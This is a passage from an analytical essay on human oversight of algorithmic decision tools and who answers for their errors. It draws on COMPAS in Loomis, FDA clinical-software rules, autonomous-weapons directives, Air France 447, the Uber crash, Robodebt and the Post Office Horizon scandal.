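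None of these rules specifies how often a reviewer should disagree with a tool, but records of how often reviewers do can still be useful. In Department B, 31% of flags are wrong, so an officer who has accepted 1,000 in a row has probably accepted about 310 mistakes. That is hard to call meaningful involvement. But an officer who rejected 310 of the flags at random would look more careful on record and would still let about 214 of the mistakes through.

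### Warnings for judges

In 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The COMPAS tool rated him a high risk, the judge mentioned this at sentencing, and Loomis received six years in prison. He appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS would not reveal how it calculated the scores, so he could not challenge their accuracy.

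The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could at least check the information that went into his score, much of which came from his own answers and public records. But it ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that support the sentence by themselves. It also required any report containing a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

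- the company keeps secret how it weighs the factors
- the scores rest on data about groups, so they cannot single out a particular high-risk person
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody had yet completed a study testing the tool on Wisconsin's own population.

These warnings cover important limits of the tool, and a judge can understand them without knowing computer science. The last one is about local validation, which the AI Act does not expressly require of deployers. But the warnings give no quantities. A judge who reads that the tool may overrate minority offenders' risk does not learn by how much, or whether it did so for this defendant. After reading the same warnings, one judge might ignore the score, another might treat "high" as "medium", and a third might change nothing.

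The court also accepted a partial explanation. Checking the inputs would have exposed a mistake such as a conviction that belonged to somebody else, but Loomis could not check whether the tool gave too much weight to a correct fact.

### When a doctor can check the reasoning

American law on medical software treats explanation and evidence of performance as partial substitutes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and requires evidence of safety and effectiveness for many of them. The Cures Act exempts some software that advises doctors. One condition is that the doctor can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software.

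A program that recommends a lower dose of a drug because the patient's kidneys are working poorly may be exempt if it shows the test result and the published guideline behind the advice, since a doctor can check both. If another program recommends the same dose without showing a reason, the FDA can treat it as a device and require its maker to show that it works. The law therefore sometimes lets an explanation make up for weaker evidence of performance, provided the user can check the explanation.

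Software that analyses medical images is outside the exemption even if it can show how it reached its output, so a heat map would not exempt a program that reads chest X-rays. This seems sensible given the experiment in which heat maps failed to undo the harm from biased models. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA also considered urgency, reasoning that automation bias increases in an emergency because the doctor has too little time to consider other information. It revised the guidance in January 2026, mainly to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation, but kept the condition about independent review, which is in the statute.

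The weakness of this approach is that doctors who can review a recommendation may not do so. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning could have checked it, but they don't seem to have done so closely. If doctors treat the exempt program the same way, patients have neither the doctor's check nor the evidence the FDA would have required.

### Autonomous weapons

Weapons have some of the highest stakes, but the AI Act does not apply to tools used only for military purposes. The American rule, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 version does not define an appropriate level, because the Defense Department expected the level to vary with the weapon and the situation.

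The directive is more specific about what people must understand. The armed forces must train commanders and operators in how a system works and in its abilities and limits under realistic conditions. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and operators must get clear feedback on what the system is doing. Developers must test systems realistically, including against an enemy who tries to disrupt them. Senior officials must also approve some types of weapon before development and again before use.

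Like Directive 3000.09, Canada's directive relies on training and senior approval when the stakes are high, and neither directive sets a maximum error rate. The drone that was 95% accurate, but whose targets would be civilian half the time, would not break a numerical limit, so the commander would have to recognise the problem and refuse to use it in that area. Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to follow the law of war, which prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm but does not define "excessive" as an error rate either.

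### Matching the explanation to the decision

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a three-step method for deciding how much explanation a tool needs. The first step is to describe the context: who will receive the explanation, under what conditions people use the tool, how much harm it could do and what the law requires. The second is to find out which explanations are technically possible. The third is to choose among them after considering seven kinds of costs, including the cost of creating and storing records of decisions.

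Global explanations describe how a tool works overall, while local ones concern a single output. The driver of a partly automated car may need to know only that the car has not recognised a cyclist ahead. An engineer investigating a crash needs a detailed record of how the car reached its decisions, which would overwhelm the driver.

For the fraud tool, the first step shows that different people need different explanations. The claimant needs a local explanation to know what to dispute. The officer needs a local one to know what to check and a global one to know where flags tend to be wrong. An auditor mainly needs the global results, broken down by group. The rules above usually provide for only some of this. *Loomis* gives judges global warnings but no local explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* gives the affected person a local explanation but doesn't directly help the official who decides.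 Canada's 2023 text comes closest at Level III, where staff learn how the system works and people receive reasons for a refusal.

Rules most often neglect the second step. A law can require a meaningful explanation of an opaque model when no available method can produce an accurate one. The deployer might then give an explanation that only sounds right, use a simpler model, or stop using the tool for that decision. The Court of Justice ruled out the first option by requiring an explanation of the procedure "actually" applied. The AI Act's phrase "where applicable" lets a developer describe what explanations the tool offers without showing that they are accurate.

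To illustrate the third step, suppose that writing individual reasons costs Department B €20 per claim. Explaining all 2,600 flags would cost €52,000. If the explanations helped 100 of the 800 wrongly flagged claimants get their money back sooner, sparing each €1,000 worth of harm, they would be worth €100,000. Explaining the other 7,400 results would cost another €148,000 and help almost nobody, since those claimants received their payments. This supports Canada's approach of requiring individual reasons only for refusals.

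Beaudouin and colleagues hold that explanations are socially useful only when their total benefits exceed their costs. Lazar would probably object that citizens are entitled to know how officials use their power, even when the costs of telling them exceed the benefits. The method can partly accommodate this, because it includes legal requirements in the first step and costs only in the third. A department could therefore treat the claimant's right to reasons as fixed and use the calculation to decide how detailed they should be. But somebody still has to put a price on the harm to claimants, and if the department does, it has the same reason to choose a low figure as when it sets the threshold for a flag.

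The rules set some numerical requirements for record-keeping and human review. Under the AI Act, deployers must keep a high-risk tool's logs for at least six months, and two people must confirm some biometric matches. Canada's 2023 text required one or two expert reviewers. But no rule described here specifies what share of flags must be correct, how closely an explanation must match the model, or how many of a tool's mistakes a trained officer must catch. A claimant in the EU challenging a fraud tool therefore cannot point to a legal limit that the tool exceeded, and would have to persuade a regulator or a court that the tool's accuracy was not "appropriate".

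## Who is responsible when the user never had the means to judge the tool?

A claimant who wrongly loses a benefit can usually find out which officer stopped it. The manager who gave that officer 90 flagged files a day, or the developer who left the error rates out of the instructions, is much harder to find. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame often lands on the person nearest to a complex system, even if that person had little control over it. The reputations of the system and the people who designed and bought it stay intact.

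### Pilots, drivers and radiation technicians

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot stopped working, so the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, the plane stalled, and it crashed about four minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The crew should have known that pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

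But Elish points out that two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where they mostly monitored the controls. Neither pilot at the controls could feel what the other was doing. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew the sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports mostly blamed the pilots.

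Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, by that standard only the pilot can have failed. A benefits department could similarly reason that its fraud tool works as long as officers can override it, which would make every mistake that got through an officer's mistake.

The nearest person may still deserve some of the blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver was looking down. But Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's original automatic braking while its own software was driving. Devitt adds that Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one the year before, and that the car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the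 impact. Researchers have known since the Second World War that people's attention drifts when they monitor a system that rarely needs them. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no criminal charge. It was fair to hold the driver responsible for not watching the road, but Uber had made that failure more likely and more dangerous.

Users don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its screen indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. Investigators traced the problem to the software, and the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks the technicians escaped blame partly because they could not see the malfunction, and partly because the public heard about the accidents only after months of investigation. People are more likely to blame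 a user who seems to have had a chance to step in. Requiring an officer to review every flag always makes it seem that the officer had that chance, even if the officer has four minutes per file.

### Can a human oversight rule do harm?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that governments require human oversight of algorithms without checking whether people can do it effectively. He thinks this requirement also makes flawed tools look acceptable. A department can answer almost any complaint about a tool by saying that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person if the decision is wrong. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a mistaken face-recognition match, for example, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. Wisconsin's Supreme Court similarly relied on judges to compensate for the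 weaknesses of a secret risk score when it upheld Eric Loomis's sentence.

Green wants the institution to be responsible for justifying the tool instead. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight the agency proposes. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. According to Hindi (2025), in *Green*, he told the Financial Times in 2025 that human overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review.

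The main reply is that claimants may be worse off with no officer. A claimant can tell an officer that the address is a hostel, but may have nobody to tell if the decision comes in an automated letter. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use Kiener's idea of answerability to give another reason to want a named person, which is that people affected by a harm have the power to demand a justification even if nobody can reconstruct how the software reached its result. On this view, a named official can be valuable to a claimant even if they rarely catch the tool's mistakes.

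This reply is convincing only if several conditions hold:

- The official can find out what part the tool played and how often it is wrong in similar cases.
- The official can refuse to act on an output, or reverse a decision, without being punished for it.
- The official has enough time, and tests on files with known errors show that officials in the same job do catch them.
- If the official cannot answer the claimant, somebody with control over the tool has to.

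If these conditions don't hold, the official may still be a useful contact, but the department should not blame them for the tool's errors.

### Robodebt

Two of the best-documented failures of government decision software did not involve machine learning. One was Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic.

From 2015, the Department of Human Services tried to recover overpaid benefits by checking the fortnightly earnings people had reported against tax records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the department took each person's annual income from the tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights.

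Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13. They correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. Their income for the year was $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight. The department would infer that they had hidden $500 in each fortnight on benefits, or $6,500 in all. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a simplified, hypothetical rate), they would appear to owe $3,250.

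Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't have steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission on Robodebt, pointed out in The Conversation that averaging is especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't line up.

The inference should have prompted a check, but the department invited claimants to disprove it themselves and demanded the money if they didn't. The scheme covered benefits going back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people might have needed payslips that were several years old. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people.

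Officials were advised in 2014 that the scheme's use of averaging to calculate benefits might not be consistent with social security law. The royal commission found that the March 2015 proposal to Cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. Ministers could have stopped the scheme at that point, but the proposal left out the main reason to do so.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman had another chance to catch the problem in 2017, when it investigated the scheme after public criticism. It concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the department resumed it after a pause. In September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income that November. It later cancelled the debts and repaid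 the money.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. In March 2026 it found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of another department while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission found that the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was the minister in 2015 and later became prime minister, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

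The commission examined particular events and asked whether anyone had been corrupt in the legal sense. Its findings therefore don't settle everyone's moral responsibility, including whether someone in a position to ask how the scheme worked should have done so.

Robodebt shows that a tool can be explicable and still be unsafe. Anyone can follow the calculation, and a person with old payslips could show where it went wrong. But the officials who understood the legal problem did not tell the people who could have acted on it, and the department made claimants prove their innocence. The royal commission found, in extracts that Self-Employed Australia reproduced, that the Ombudsman, the information commissioner and the appeals tribunal had all failed to hinder the scheme.

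### Horizon

Horizon was ordinary accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, had to use it to record their business. If it counted a customer's £2,000 deposit twice, the branch would appear to be missing £2,000 that it had never received. The Post Office blamed sub-postmasters for such shortfalls, made many repay them, and prosecuted others for theft or fraud.

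According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, around 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

The sub-postmasters became a moral crumple zone. They were nearest to the software, and blaming them protected its reputation. They were also decision subjects, because prosecutors and courts used Horizon's output to judge the sub-postmasters' guilt. To defend themselves, they needed to show that the software could be wrong, but BTW Media notes that Fujitsu controlled important technical evidence.

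The Post Office had much more information. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer* reports that, according to evidence at the hearings, the Post Office knew Horizon had bugs when it introduced the software. Prosecution witnesses changed their statements at the Post Office's prompting, and lawyers hid evidence that would have undermined the prosecutions. Williams found that a number of employees, some senior, knew or at least should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*).

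Training in how accounting software fails might have helped a judge who convicted someone on this evidence, but it could not have supplied the evidence that the lawyers withheld. The Post Office could have stopped the prosecutions as soon as it had reason to doubt the data, and Fujitsu could have made sure the courts knew about the errors. Computer Weekly reported the sub-postmasters' problems in 2009, but they did not win in the High Court until ten years later.

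Paula Vennells, a former Post Office chief executive, told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting", according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. The inquiry has yet to publish its conclusions about her role. In general, though, having trusted a system is a weaker excuse the more power a person had to test it. A chief executive can order an independent investigation, while a benefits officer who distrusts a fraud tool may be able to do little more than write to a manager.

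The inquiry has already found fault with organisations as well as people. TechMarketView (2025) quotes Williams as describing "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by a number of individuals and the Post Office and Fujitsu as institutions. The Post Office (2025) has apologised and accepted that, as an organisation, it failed sub-postmasters. BTW Media reports that victims had received about £1.6 billion in redress by late June 2026.

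It is taking far longer to hold individuals responsible. In July 2026, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had still not published five volumes of its report, and it has to let the people it criticises respond first. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warned that this could take up to five years longer without more staff. The people who may have been responsible for prosecuting sub-postmasters are rightly getting a careful investigation. The sub-postmasters should have had one too, but the Post Office prosecuted them on the strength of a computer record.

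### Tracing a bad decision back to its causes

In work on military teams, Devitt does not blame people who, through no fault of their own, lacked the knowledge, power or freedom to make the right decision. This offers a way to separate the user's responsibility from everyone else's.

Devitt also uses the political scientist Neta Crawford's distinction between three kinds of unintended harm to civilians. Some harms are genuine accidents. Others are systemic, resulting from an army's rules, training and procedures. In the third kind, commanders foresee the harm and accept it as a military necessity. Crawford argues that armies often describe systemic harms as accidents or blame them on a few bad soldiers.

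The same distinction applies to the benefits department. In Department B, 69% of flags were correct. If the department tells officers to suspend every flagged claim, it accepts in advance that 31 in every 100 suspensions will hit an honest person. Those wrongful suspensions are a foreseeable result of the instruction, not of carelessness by the officers who followed it.

An attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows how an inquiry can fail to hold people responsible at a high enough level. An American gunship killed 42 people there, and the military disciplined 12 of the 16 personnel involved, including a general. Devitt objects that nobody higher up took responsibility for the combination of people and technology that led to the attack. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never got an answer.

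In the benefits department, an investigator can start from what the officer was unable to do and look for the choice that caused it:

| Choice | What the officer could not do | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the tool without testing it on local claims | Know how often flags are right here | The manager who approved the purchase |
| Setting a quota of 90 files a day | Telephone claimants or check addresses | The manager who set the quota |
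| Withholding error rates for young claimants | Give those flags less weight | Whoever had the figures, at the developer or the department |
| Giving no training on the tool | Recognise claims unlike those it learned from | The head of the service |

The investigator can also estimate how much difference each choice made. Suppose Department B's officers catch 70% of wrong flags when they have 20 minutes per file, but only 20% when they have four. Of the 800 honest people whom the tool flags, 240 would lose their payments at 20 minutes per file and 640 at four. The quota therefore accounts for 400 wrongful suspensions, and replacing the officers with equally skilled people would not prevent any of them.

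With so many people involved, each might claim that their own part was too small to matter. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* helps to answer this, although it is about AI agents, which carry out many actions by themselves. A person who uses an agent cannot check every action, so Baum and colleagues propose setting the agent's goals, limits and conditions for asking for help beforehand, then inspecting what it did and revising the instructions. If something goes wrong, they ask how:

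- If the person set sensible instructions and checked the results carefully, but harm happened anyway, the person owes an explanation without being to blame.
- If the person set careless instructions or skipped the checks, the person may be to blame.
- If the system could not follow sensible instructions, its provider has to answer.

As in Kiener's example of the crash in the fog, several people may have to answer for the same harm, and one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. Baum and colleagues also hold that nobody should deploy a high-risk system until people can properly oversee it.

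Their account covers one person in charge of one or more agents and explicitly excludes cases where an institution is in charge. Some philosophers doubt that an organisation can be morally responsible, since it cannot feel guilt. Devitt acknowledges this dispute and assumes that armies can be. Either way, an organisation can give reasons, pay compensation and change its procedures. But if only the organisation pays, the people who made the harmful choices may lose nothing. Robodebt's victims settled with the Australian government for 1.2 billion dollars, and taxpayers ultimately bear such costs. A department therefore needs named people who answer for the purchase, workload, data and training, as well as for each decision.

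Devitt suggests interviewing the people who work with a system to find weak points before anyone gets hurt. The questions ask whether, at each point in a decision, they felt responsible, were free to apply their own judgment, and had the skills and knowledge they needed. An officer might reply that rejecting a flag always means a difficult talk with a manager. The department could check that answer against its records.

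### What jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

The law can also influence whether users dare to disagree with a tool. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors. They read about a doctor who received dosing advice from an AI system, then chose a dose that harmed the patient. The system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice.

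Participants judged doctors more favourably if they followed the tool's advice to give the standard dose than if they rejected it. When the tool recommended an unusual dose, doctors got no similar protection from rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose. Following the tool can therefore help a doctor's defence, but keeping to normal practice when the tool advises otherwise may not.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

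| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants were much harsher when the AI had been right. When the AI also missed the problem, there was no statistically significant reduction in blame compared with having no AI. Participants were less likely to find fault with the radiologist when they learned how accurate the AI was. In one version, they read that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, which makes it easier to see why a careful radiologist might reject one.

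Participants in such experiments read short descriptions. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. But doctors may still change how they work if they expect jurors to react this way.

This could harm patients. In the sepsis example, where a miss was nine times as bad as a needless examination, the threshold for acting was 10%. Suppose the same threshold is right for a radiologist's tests, but fear of being sued for ignoring an alert makes a miss seem 19 times as bad. The radiologist's threshold drops to 5%, so patients with a 5% to 10% chance of disease will get tests that are likely to do them more harm than good. If the hospital then counts the radiologist's agreement as evidence that the tool works, it will overestimate how useful the alerts are.

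A benefits officer may face similar pressure. If the officer rejects a flag and the claim turns out to be fraudulent, the file shows they ignored a warning. If they accept a wrong flag, they can say they followed the system. Accepting every flag is therefore safest for the officer, even one with no automation bias. To counter this, the department could judge overrides by what the officer knew at the time, and review a random sample of accepted flags as carefully as it reviews overrides that went wrong.

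If officers take the blame for wrongful suspensions, the department has less reason to buy a better tool or hire more staff. And if it can escape responsibility by not knowing the tool's error rates, it is better off not measuring them. Investigators can remove that advantage by asking what the department should have known, as Williams did with the Post Office. A department that could have tested its flags on a few hundred old claims should not be able to use the missing results as a defence.
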